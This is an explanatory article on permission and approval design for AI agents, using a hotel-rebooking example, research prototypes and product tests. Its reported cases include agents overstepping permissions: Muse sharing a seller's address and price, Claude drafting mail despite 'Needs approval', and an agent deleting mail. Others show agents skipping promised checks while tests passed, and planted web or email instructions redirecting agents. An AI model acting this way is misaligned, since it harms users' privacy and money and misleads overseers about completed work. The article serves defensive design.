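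The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrated this kind of theft on a real product, moving data from one site to another through the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. It also found the preconditions for the same attack in three other products. Ordinary browsers have a rule that stops one site from reading another's data, but an agent that reads and acts on both sites can carry the data across.

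### The address that went to a buyer

An agent can also leak private information with no attacker involved. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse struck a deal with a buyer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address. The buyer came to the house late that night, and Muse had answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew none of this until the buyer had arrived.

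According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), people could limit Muse's permissions to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. To reduce approval fatigue, Meta designed Muse to ask before more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user had already authorised.

Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from an "always allow" permission. He had granted it when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which included his pickup address. He had assumed the agent would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

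Neither of Muse's two actions looks alarming by itself. Reading Robb's own profile is an ordinary read, and he had asked Muse to answer the buyer. The harm came from putting private data into a message to a stranger, and a permission for "Marketplace" covers both actions. Sharing the address was part of the agent's job, since a seller who offers pickup has to give it out eventually, but Robb would have wanted to choose the buyer and the time, and to be at home. A prompt such as "Send your home address to this buyer, for pickup tonight?" would have let him make that choice with one tap.

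Most of the public account of the cause comes from Robb, although Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. Sorting actions better would not have prevented every error. On another item, Muse seems to have signalled that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* also reports that the agent accepted a low offer. Haggling was part of the task, so only a limit on the amount would have prevented that.

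### Four classes in place of two

Writing covers an even wider range of actions than reading, from saving a draft to paying €420. The label for destructive tools doesn't separate these actions well, because it distinguishes destroying from adding. Sending a message and booking a room both add something, so an honest developer could mark both tools as not destructive, even though the sender can't reliably get the message back and the hotel may keep the money. The protocol's hint about the outside world would flag both tools, but it would also flag one that only searches the web.

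A designer can deal with most of this by splitting each authority once more. An action that changes nothing and discloses nothing is a plain *read* if the data isn't private, and it can run without a prompt. If the data is private, the action is a *private read*, and the user should agree to the particular source, such as the mailbox, before the agent opens it.

An action that changes something is a *reversible write* if it affects only the user's own things and the user can fully undo it. The agent can take it without asking, as long as the user can see the change. An action that reaches other people, moves money or can't be undone is an *irreversible or outward write*, and needs the user's approval each time. If an action fits more than one class, the strictest applies.

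| Step of the trip | Class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar | Private read | Entries show where the traveller will be and with whom |
| 2. Search mail for bookings | Private read | The search runs over the whole mailbox |
| 3. Compare hotels on the web | Read | The pages are public, but their text is untrusted |
| 4. Draft a message | Reversible write | Nobody else sees it, and the traveller can delete it |
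| 5. Move the calendar entries | Reversible write | The traveller can move them back |
| 6. Cancel the old hotel | Irreversible or outward write | The hotel may give the room to someone else |
| 7. Book a new hotel for €420 | Irreversible or outward write | Money leaves the account |
| 8. Send the message | Irreversible or outward write | Two colleagues receive it |

If the agent had to ask before every write, it would interrupt the traveller five times, including once for a draft that nobody else can see, but it would search the mailbox without asking. With the four classes, the traveller answers one question about the calendar and mailbox together, and one each at steps 6, 7 and 8. That is only one question fewer. The main benefit is that each question now concerns private data or a step with consequences outside the traveller's own account.

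Some steps can change class. If the calendar entries at step 5 have guests, moving the entries may send the guests a notice, which makes the step an outward write. The same tool may move a private reminder or a meeting with forty people, so an agent's software has to look at the details of a call as well as the tool's name.

Step 3 is hard to classify. Opening a hotel's page is just a read for an agent that knows nothing about the traveller, but after step 2 the agent has private mail it could leak. One remedy is to tighten the rules during the session, so that once the agent has read both private data and untrusted text, its software treats every action that could carry data outside as an outward write. The Model Context Protocol maintainers discuss a rule of this kind, and some of the new labels under discussion would supply the information required to apply it. Users would see more prompts,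 though, because most useful tasks involve both private data and the web.

Another remedy is to keep the two apart. Salerno and colleagues describe a proposal by Kravchenko and colleagues in which an agent handles untrusted material in a disposable branch of its work. The branch returns only checked results in a fixed format, and the software discards the rest. For the trip, one branch would compare hotels using the city and the dates but nothing from the mailbox, and return names, prices and cancellation terms. An instruction to forward mail would not fit that format and would be discarded, but the hotel could still lie about its price.

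### Who sorts the tools

Eight steps are easy to sort by hand, but an agent that connects to new services as it works may encounter hundreds of tools whose developers have never heard of the four classes. A person or an automated system has to sort those tools too.

Yan tested whether a model could do this sorting. Yan picked 120 tools from a collection of 538 across 36 servers, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool by what it can do (such as read, create, delete, send or spend), what sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. These separate labels capture cases that the verb alone would miss. For example, looking up a bank record is a read, but it involves sensitive financial data.

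Yan then compared the people's labels for the actions with those from four automatic methods. One method imitated account scopes by assigning each tool to a broad level (read, write or admin) and giving it all the action labels for that level. Its labels exactly matched the human labels for 20 of the 120 tools, or 16.7%. Matching keywords in the tools' names and descriptions reached 43.3%, as did copying the labels of the most similar tool. A language model prompted with definitions of the categories reached 72.5%.

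Scopes scored low partly because the test required an exact match. A method that assigns labels in groups will nearly always include an extra one, which exact matching counts as an error. When Yan checked only whether the tool's main action was right, the scopes reached 75.8% and the model 90.0%. Broad levels therefore usually identify a tool's main action, but they group it with many others. A traveller who wants to allow drafts and forbid payments needs a finer distinction.

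The model's 72.5% is also slightly inflated because it includes 20 tools that Yan had used to refine the instructions. The model matched exactly on 69.0% of the other 100. It agreed with people on data sensitivity, which separates a private read from a plain one, for 77.8% of these tools. However, the tools were harder than those an average agent would encounter.

To test the effect of these mistakes, Yan simulated a rule of "never" for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have let through. Yan then had the software ask the user whenever the model reported low confidence. This reduced the misses only from 14% to 11% and raised the share of needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model rarely reported low confidence when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

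The model was not always consistent either. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. A traveller's rule against spending money could therefore block a booking tool one evening and allow it on another, unless the software reuses the first label. Reusing it makes the rule predictable, but if the label is wrong, the software will keep applying it.

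Yan judges the mapper too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own. A newer model than the one in the test, Claude Sonnet 5, might well make fewer mistakes. But any model that sorts tools by their descriptions has the same weakness as the read-only label, because the tool's developer writes both. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive.

The 14% also matters less if the sorting is not the only safeguard. If the model mistakes a sending tool for a reading tool but the token allows only reading, Google's server rejects the call. A developer with a few dozen tools can label them by hand, as Yan's three annotators did for 120 tools, and treat any new tool as an irreversible or outward write until someone has looked at it.

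## Showing the plan before asking for access

A read-only token is enough for the first three steps of the trip. Those steps give the agent the dates, the old booking and the price of a new room, so it can list the changes it would make. A developer can build the permission flow around this list. The traveller states the task, and the agent uses narrow read authority, or none, to draft a *plan preview*, a list of the steps it proposes to take. The traveller then edits, rejects or accepts the plan, and sees a request for write authority only after accepting it.

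If the traveller rejects the plan, the agent never gets permission to send or cancel anything, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it later. The traveller also sees why the agent is asking for write access, unlike in the picnic example, where the unexplained request on Tuesday looked like phishing.

### How much to read first

The traveller should see a plan before granting access, but the agent needs some access to write a useful plan. Until it has searched the mailbox, it can't say which hotel it would cancel or that cancelling costs €80 after midnight. Designers have dealt with this problem in three ways.

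One option is to plan from the request alone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that comes close. Its lead agent asks a question if the task is unclear, then writes a plan. While planning, it can search the web and look up saved plans from earlier tasks. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in the chat or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. It needs approval again if it later has to change the plan, and a separate check requires approval for actions that seem irreversible or harmful.

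An agent can write this kind of plan without private data, and the user can still correct the approach. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it, and changes the step. For the trip, however, the plan could only include a line such as "find the hotel booking and cancel it", so the traveller would have no specific booking or fee to check.

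Another way is to start with a mostly read-only stage. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's plan mode lets Claude read the project but blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Where the automatic reviewer is available, Claude can also run commands that the reviewer approves. The user has to change the mode with the program's own controls, because asking Claude in the chat to change it has no effect.

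The software has to enforce the planning stage, because instructions to the model are not enough. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for Excel that Microsoft has since released, and they describe it in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026). In early experiments, they gave a single agent instructions for both planning and carrying out the plan, and it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They then split the work between two agents. The planning agent has no editing tools, and the agent that carries out the plan can read it and mark steps as done but can't rewrite them.

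Reading a spreadsheet that the user has just opened is fairly harmless, but reading a mailbox is riskier, so for the trip the traveller should first agree to let the agent read mail and the calendar. The developer still has to restrict which web addresses the agent can open at this stage.

The remaining option is a plan that lists what the agent does not know. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a planning tool for coding agents in which each plan records what the agent inspected and what it could not reach. The plan also lists the agent's assumptions and the basis for each: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a check the agent will make later, or nothing. An assumption without evidence in the code must come with a later check or a note on what happens if it is false. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions.

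Interviews with ten software practitioners had shown why this was needed. One described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems, even though a page deep in another team's wiki ruled it out. Another pointed out that some constraints exist only "in someone's head". An agent could not discover those through read access.

For the trip, the second and third options work well together. The agent reads the calendar and mail, compares hotels, and lists the remaining gaps in the plan. A traveller who doesn't want to give the agent access to their mailbox could paste in the hotel's confirmation email and get a plan with a few more gaps.

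### What to put in each line

Here is a plan for the trip that many agents might plausibly write:

1. Review your schedule and existing bookings.
2. Find a suitable hotel for the new dates.
3. Update your reservations and calendar.
4. Let the relevant people know.

The four lines are accurate, and the traveller would probably accept them, but they would also fit an agent that cancels the wrong hotel, spends €900 on a new one and writes to the whole department.

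The traveller can check a line of the plan only if it includes the action, its object, the data the agent will use, the recipient or amount, and whether the traveller can undo the step. Steps 1 to 3 only read data, so the agent can complete them before it writes the plan, which then covers the other five steps.

| Step | Action and object | Data used | Recipient or amount | Can the traveller undo it? |
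|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Draft a message about the new dates | New dates, hotel name | Nobody yet | Yes |
| 5 | Move the trip's three calendar entries by a week | New dates | Nobody, as the entries have no guests | Yes |
| 6 | Cancel the Hotel Mercator, Tuesday and Wednesday night | Booking number from the confirmation email | €0 until midnight, then €80 | No, the hotel may sell the room |
| 7 | Book the Hotel Linden for the same nights a week later | Name, email address, saved card | €420 | No, the rate is non-refundable |
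| 8 | Send the message from step 4 | New dates, hotel name | Ana and Jonas | No |

Below the table, the agent would list what it could not find or has not seen: "I found no train or flight booking in your email, so I have assumed there is none to change. I have not seen your employer's limit on hotel prices."

The traveller can now catch several kinds of mistake. There may be a train ticket in an app that the agent can't see, Jonas may have left the project, or the traveller may want a refundable room because the dates could shift again. The traveller can also see that the agent would cancel the old room before it has a new one, and can swap steps 6 and 7. An approval prompt for step 6 alone would probably not have revealed this problem, since the cancellation looks fine by itself.

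Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, gives product designers similar advice. The preview should use plain language, such as "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco", instead of the name of a software function and a booking code. It should also let the user proceed, edit the plan or take over the job. Yocco's sample plan for a cancelled flight would not fully pass the five-part test. It gives the new flight's number and time and the people who will get the itinerary, but leaves out the price of the new seat, the refund amount and whether the traveller can reverse either step.

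Five facts per step would make a long plan unreadable. One of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed would read at most a page before accepting a plan, and five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy or its steps overloaded. Kumar and colleagues limited their agent to seven steps of one sentence each. A developer could shorten the lines for reversible steps, such as the draft, and keep all five facts for steps that spend money, reach other people or can't be undone.

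In an early study for *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate on-screen interfaces, users wanted to change a single step without having the agent rewrite the whole plan, and they wanted a clear summary of what had changed. Without that summary, a traveller who asks for a refundable room has to reread the whole plan to check that Ana and Jonas are still the only recipients.

### Rejected plans and approved prompts

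Anthropic found that people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people look much harder at plans, but the gap could have other causes.

The simplest explanation is that a plan contains more to object to. Suppose people dislike 3% of an agent's individual choices, and a plan contains 16 independent choices. The chance that they dislike at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. On these invented assumptions, someone who paid the same attention to plans and prompts would produce both of Anthropic's figures. Plans would still have an advantage, because one look covers 16 choices, but the figures would not show that people look at plans more carefully.

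Rejecting a plan may also be a way to ask for a better one. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers use the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. The agents presented 39 versions of their plans, and the developers sent 21 back for revision, but every developer eventually accepted a plan. If Anthropic counts a request for changes as a rejection, we would expect a high rejection rate even from people who intend to approve the job once the plan is refined. Refusing a single command is a much less useful way to ask for such changes.

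The tasks probably differ too, since people may choose plan mode for large or unfamiliar jobs but see permission prompts in all kinds of work. A fair test would show two groups the same dangerous step, one group as a line in a plan and the other as a permission prompt. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands covered only prompts.

Rejection rates also vary by product. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. Yocco suggests that designers aim for users to accept more than 85% of plans without editing them. That target is a reasonable measure of how well the agent understands people, but an agent could also reach it by writing plans that nobody reads closely.

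The *Waypoint* interviews provide direct evidence of such shallow reading. Of the ten practitioners interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their time on them or simply passed them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Often they expected to check the code later or knew they could reverse the change. Those are reasonable grounds for a programmer to skim a plan, but the traveller cannot rely on a later check or reversal.

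### Plausible plans and harmful edits

The largest experiment on these questions, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), recruited 248 people online to work with an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. Everyone did the same six simulated errands: currency trades, a credit-card payment, a television repair, an alarm, a pair of flights and a trip to Japan. The agent's initial plan was flawed for the first three errands and correct for the other three.

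The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. Two groups could edit the plan and two could not. Within each pair, one group approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while the other let it run. After the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

Most participants trusted the plans, including the flawed ones. Among people who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' tidy structure made them convincing, and one participant said the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

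Editing helped with one flawed plan. For the currency errand, the agent had put two trades into one step, but its software could carry out only one action per step, so the second trade never happened. Nobody got a correct result without editing, and 10% to 13% did with it, by splitting the step. The gain was small even though the tutorial had taught people to look for this flaw.

On the three errands with a perfect initial plan, editing made the plans worse on average. The effect was largest on the alarm errand, where 95% and 89% of participants in the two groups got a correct result without editing, compared with 75% and 82% with editing. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

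Editing a plan can still help real travellers, who know things the agent doesn't and have their own preferences. The experiment couldn't measure this benefit because the errands were not the participants' own and each had a correct answer set by the researchers, so an edit to a perfect plan could only do harm. In the Magentic-UI study, seven of the 12 users edited plans before the agent started, usually to add preferences.

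Newer models should produce far fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5 did, but the misplaced trust may be harder to get rid of because better models also write more convincing plans. Felder and colleagues found a hint of this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their study, 16 developers each planned one software feature with a built-in plan mode and another with Waypoint. They were more willing to let the agent carry out the better-looking Waypoint plan on its own (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but they did not do significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

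### Questions before the plan

Waypoint did change what people asked for. The developers made 83 separate comments and requests with it and 54 with the built-in modes. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times rather than six, and corrected what the software should do 15 times rather than seven. Reviewing and revising a plan also took longer, at 18 minutes on average compared with eight. That may be worthwhile for a large software feature, but if moving the trip by hand takes an hour, an 18-minute review uses up nearly a third of the time saved.

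Clarifying questions may get the same information with less effort. Kumar and colleagues had 24 spreadsheet users do two similar tasks, one with plan mode and one without. Tasks included making a household budget and choosing a holiday from a table of destinations. In plan mode, the agent asked 99 questions and people answered 88 of them. Those answers produced 37% of the new requirements people expressed, compared with 7% from reading the plan. If someone skipped a question, the agent didn't ask it again, but if it needed an answer, it made an assumption and listed it in the plan.

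Only ten of these 24 users changed the first version of the plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to. They preferred plan mode on most of the survey's questions, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without it. Kumar and colleagues argue that controls can be valuable even when people don't use them, because having them makes people feel in control. That seems fair for a spreadsheet, but when the next screen is a request for permission to spend €420, feeling in control without using the controls could make people less careful.

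For the trip, the agent might therefore start with two or three questions, such as whether the new dates are final, how much the room may cost and who needs to know. People often find it hard to include these details in their original request. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble specifying their goals in ordinary language, and some used planning to negotiate with the agent, asking why it wanted to do something a certain way. A question about the budget takes seconds to answer, and the traveller then doesn't have to spot a price that is too high in a table.

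### When the agent leaves the plan

The main objection to showing the plan first is that a plan is only the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. It may be wrong or incomplete, and the agent may abandon it. In a study by He and colleagues, the agent had a perfect plan in 717 cases, but the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Usually the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action.

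Current models follow plans better, but still not perfectly. After their study, Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans with nobody watching. They traced 51 commitments that the developers had added to the plans, such as a 30-day limit for keeping deleted items, and found that the agents followed 42. The agents followed 31 of 33 commitments in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in plans from the built-in modes, though the two sets contained different kinds of commitments.

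Most of the missed commitments in the built-in modes were promised checks. One developer had the agent include in its plan a final comparison of the result with every requirement, but the agent finished without doing it. Another agent stopped after the server work and left out the planned changes to the website and the phone app. Its work still passed all the researchers' tests, so a developer who had approved the plan and glanced at the test results would have thought the job was done.

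An agent can also have good reasons to depart from a plan. The Hotel Linden, for instance, may sell out while the traveller is reading. On a set of deliberately awkward web games, Magentic-UI's agent had to make a new plan in 53% of tasks. Forcing an agent to stick to its first plan would not always help. *From Plan to Action* (2026), an analysis of 21,120 runs by coding agents, found that agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Reminding the agents of the plan periodically reduced violations, but a reminder is only text for the model to read and doesn't stop an action.

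None of these failures involves an attacker. An attacker could also divert the agent with a planted instruction at step 7 while the accepted plan stays unchanged on the screen. The plan might even make things worse by reassuring people. One practitioner in the *Waypoint* interviews barely reviewed the finished code after reading the plan.

The objection holds for a plan that is only text. Suppose the traveller accepts the table above, and the agent then gets permission to send any message to anyone and charge any amount to the card. Ana and Jonas's names and the €420 figure helped the traveller decide, but they don't limit what the agent can do. To protect the traveller if the plan is wrong or the agent abandons it, the developer has to limit the permission to what the plan lists, so that software outside the model blocks a message to a third person or a €900 charge for a room.

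## Turning an approved plan into a limited grant

Once the traveller accepts the plan, the developer's software turns it into permissions that a program can check. It lists the tool calls each step needs and the data they touch, then looks up the narrowest scopes that allow those calls. Scopes can't express everything in the plan, so the software adds limits such as a recipient, an amount or an end time. A program outside the agent then compares every call with this grant. If a call doesn't fit, the program blocks it and the traveller decides whether to extend the grant.

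*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should also cover how much data a tool returns to the model. This would help with the mailbox, since the developer's software could run the search itself and pass the model only the messages about bookings for the trip's dates. The token would still give access to the whole mailbox.

### The grant for the trip

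The agent finished steps 1 to 3 before it wrote the plan, so its permission to search the mail can end. Drafting the message at step 4 needs no permission. That leaves four steps to consider for the grant.

| Step | Smallest available access | Limits taken from the plan | What "full access" would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Move the calendar entries | Google's scope for changing events on the traveller's own calendars | Three named entries, new dates only, no deletion | Deleting whole calendars and changing who can see them |
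| 6. Cancel the Hotel Mercator | The hotel's site in a logged-in browser | One booking number, no fee, until midnight | Cancelling other bookings on any site where the traveller is logged in |
| 7. Book the Hotel Linden | The hotel's site in a browser | Two nights, one payment of at most €420 | Purchases at any price on any site |
| 8. Send the message | Google's scope for sending mail | Ana and Jonas, the approved text, one message | Writing to anyone, and reading or deleting all other mail |

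For steps 5 and 8, Google's servers enforce the second column but not the third. They check that the token allows sending, but they don't check that the message goes to Ana. To enforce the third column, the developer has to put a checker between the agent and Google, and the checker has to hold the token so that the agent can't bypass it. If the agent then followed an instruction on a hotel's page to forward the traveller's mail to a stranger, the checker would reject the recipient.

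Limits are harder to enforce on the hotel sites because the developer's software would have to recognise the right booking and read the total from the page, and a redesign of the site could break both. A payment card that the bank restricts to a single charge of €420 would be more dependable.

Writing "never spend more than €420" into the agent's instructions would not have the same effect as a limited grant. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for the public from Spain's data protection authority, warns that written limits guide an agent but don't replace permissions and confirmations. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete mail from her inbox.

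### Computing the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that calculates the scopes for a plan instead of asking a language model to pick them. The system uses each service's public documentation to find which calls each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy and treats it as more sensitive.

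The agent then submits its plan as a list of calls, and a solver looks for the set of scopes that covers them with the lowest total weight. Each scope *v* has a weight, which is the number of calls it allows, and a variable *x*ᵥ, which is 1 if the software requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of weight(*v*) × *x*ᵥ, on the condition that each planned call is allowed by at least one requested scope. This is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers.

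Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more calls than choosing scopes for the whole plan at once. Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A allows five calls, including the first, and scope B allows five others, including the second. Scope C allows six, including both. Picking separately gives A and B, which together allow 10 calls, while the solver picks C, which allows only six. Such overlaps are common in practice. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 calls sit on more than one branch of the hierarchy.

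Before the agent starts, MiniScope asks the user to grant any scope in the solution that they haven't already granted. It then gives the agent a session token that works only with MiniScope. A checker intercepts each call and attaches the user's real credentials only if the granted scopes allow it. The agent never holds those credentials, so it can't submit a harmless plan and then use them for something else.

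Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave five language models the plan and the documentation and asked each for the smallest set of scopes. The three commercial models matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open ones 20% to 34%. The commercial models mostly erred by choosing scopes that granted too much access. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the solver and checker added only 1% to 6% to the running time, whereas asking a model cost about six cents per request for plans that spanned several services.

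Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to find excessive access in real products. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that allowed 50 kinds of call, although its tools needed only 32. Some of the extra calls could change or delete mail, even though the product advertised read-only functions. They found six such cases among the ChatGPT and Claude connections they examined.

"Smallest" here means allowing the fewest kinds of call, which isn't always the least harmful option. A scope that can only send mail counts as small, even though one message can do more damage than twenty kinds of search. The measure also ignores how much data each call reaches. Google's scope for reading events on calendars the user owns allows more kinds of call than its scope for reading events on all calendars. If either would do, MiniScope would choose the second, which also exposes the colleagues'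 calendars. MiniScope lets developers substitute another measure, but someone then has to decide how bad each scope is.

There may not be a single best solution either, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether theirs is unique. In Google Drive, for example, an agent could read one itinerary with either the scope for editing only chosen files or the scope for reading every file. Neither scope includes all the permissions of the other, and counting calls can't settle which one the traveller should prefer.

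### Limiting the dates and the booking

MiniScope limits permissions only at the level of the scope, so if the traveller has granted permission to send mail, the agent can send a message to anyone. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system with finer limits, in which every permission pairs an action with a particular resource. Resources form a tree, so permission to read the calendar for 2026 covers June 2026, but permission for June doesn't cover July.

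Each application must supply the tree, a list of actions and two functions. The first function takes a call and its details and returns the permissions the call needs. For instance, a call to add an event on 29 June needs "create" permission for that day. The second function subtracts one permission the user has granted from what the call needs and returns the remainder. AC4A repeats this for each granted permission and allows the call only if nothing is left. It checks each action separately, so permission to read never counts towards permission to write.

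Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this on a task much like the trip. The user lets an agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocks the agent when it tries to read July or add an event in June. The user has allowed the agent to look at flights, but it needs further permission to book flight DL 1847. After the booking, AC4A blocks the agent from reading the user's credit card until the user allows that too.

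The same permissions work in a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions, and AC4A covers the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees the page. An agent with permission to read June would see the calendar but not the button for saving an event. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working file for Outlook's calendar without help from Microsoft. However, anything the file doesn't mention stays visible, so a forgotten element exposes data, and a redesign of the page can make the file useless. They regard writing and maintaining these files and functions as the system's main practical weakness.

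AC4A can also use a language model to propose permissions based on the user's request or the agent's plan. The user can edit these permissions before they take effect. This saves the traveller from choosing days and actions in a menu, but the permissions again depend on a model that can make mistakes or be manipulated by planted text. An optional mode called YOLO applies the model's proposals immediately, and Sharma and Grossman say that it offers no security beyond a record of what happened.

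The plan may also be compromised before anyone derives permissions from it. The agent wrote it after reading the hotels' pages, where a planted instruction could have led it to add a third recipient. The software would then grant permission to write to that person. Sharma and Grossman describe another system, Conseca, which avoids this by letting the model that writes the permissions see only trusted information, such as the user's request. But a model that sees only "move my trip by a week" can't know that the recipients should be Ana and Jonas. For the trip, the traveller has to notice the third name when reading the plan.

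AC4A's permissions can't yet include conditions on amounts, such as "pay at most €420", and they don't expire. To move the trip, the agent needs permission to write to Tuesday's calendar. That permission would also let it delete a dentist's appointment on the same day, and would still be in force next month. Progent, a third system that Sharma and Grossman discuss, can put conditions on the details of a tool call, such as who may receive an email. A developer would need parts of several of these systems to enforce the trip's table.

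### When a step falls outside the grant

Suppose the Hotel Linden adds a city tax and the total comes to €432. The checker blocks the payment, and the agent has to ask the traveller again. A good request would name only the difference: "The Hotel Linden now costs €432, which is €12 over your limit. Pay it?" AC4A can provide the information for this request because its subtraction leaves the permissions the agent still lacks.

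Returning to the user for permission can also expose an attack. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, which the agent adds to its plan. MiniScope then asks for permission to send and delete mail. The user wanted only a reply, so seeing "delete" in the request gives them a reason to refuse. This depends on the user reading the request, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did not notice the one they were given.

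Tight limits also block legitimate steps. After booking the new room, an agent might reasonably look for the hotel's confirmation email, but its permission to search the mail has ended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. The traveller could avoid some interruptions by allowing €450 for the room, and the developer could permit one search for a message from the Hotel Linden.

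Zhu and colleagues estimated the burden by simulating three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope had to prompt the simulated user on 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious that user was. No real people took part, so these figures don't measure how well people would answer the prompts.

### Once, this session or always

When MiniScope requests a scope, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session", "Always allow" or "Don't allow", much like app permissions on a phone. The first three differ mainly in when the permission ends. A standing rule, by contrast, can cover a kind of action across many tools, and it can also be set to "ask" or "never".

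| Choice | When it ends | A reasonable use on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Once | After one operation | Sending the message to Ana and Jonas |
| This session | When the session closes | Moving the three calendar entries |
| Always | When the user withdraws it | Reading the traveller's own calendar, if the agent often needs it |
| Standing rule | When the user changes it | "Never delete mail", for every tool |

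"Once" gives the user the tightest control, but the agent has to ask most often. "This session" suits a task with several similar steps, but only if the session contains no other task. If the traveller uses the same chat the next day to ask about a birthday present, the agent can still change the calendar. Tying the permission to the task would be better, so that it ends when the agent finishes or the traveller gives up.

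An "always allow" permission is convenient while the user's needs stay the same. Matt Robb's "always allow" for Facebook Marketplace seemed harmless until the agent sent his address to a buyer. Checking each call against the grant doesn't prevent this, because the call is within the grant. *CreepScope* (2026) likewise distinguishes authorising each action correctly from keeping access to the minimum over a grant's whole life. A system can authorise every action correctly and still leave an agent with access it no longer needs.

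The AEPD advises people not to choose "always allow" unless they really need it and understand what it covers. It also recommends limiting access to one folder or one calendar if the service allows it. If it doesn't, people should consider whether the task justifies connecting the account at all. Before approving an action, they should check the recipient, amount, date and attachment, because a summary can hide important details. They should also review their connected services regularly, and again whenever the agent gains new functions. According to *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026), the AEPD published its guide on 27 October 2026 and also advises users to learn how to revoke an agent's access before they need to.

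That is sound advice, but it leaves much of the work to users, and some products don't let them follow all of it. An expiry date set by the developer protects people who never open the settings page.

### What five products did with people's choices

Michael and Roesner divide a permission system into three parts. People *specify* what they want, for example by choosing from a menu or writing a sentence. The software *derives* an internal policy from that, by fixed rules or with the help of a model. It then *enforces* the policy while the agent works. For the trip, the traveller might specify "ask before sending". The software would then have to work out which tools send things, and the checker would have to hold every call to those tools.

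In their view, a good system requires little effort from the user, states its policies precisely and enforces them by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals they surveyed meets all three criteria. MiniScope has precise policies, but users have to answer its questions. Only six of the proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those, including MiniScope, allow this only between sessions.

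The commercial products were better at letting people revoke permissions, with one exception. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the chat versions of Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They granted each product a permission where it offered one, tried tasks under the different settings, then revoked the permission and tried again.

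In Claude Cowork, they could not revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had access when they reopened it, so a traveller who chose "this session" would have granted something much closer to "always". The only remedies they found were uninstalling the app and, where available, using the operating system's own controls.

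Claude's chat version offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". Asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the browser's log also marked the call as needing no approval. The behaviour was reproduced at least three times in June and July and reported to Anthropic on 2 July.

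A draft does little harm, and an agent could reasonably create one without asking if the setting allowed it. But the tool was labeled "Needs approval", which implies that the agent will ask first. A user who sees an unrequested draft can't tell which other tools with that label also act without approval, and the only way to prevent such drafts was to block the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner could not see the products' internal workings.

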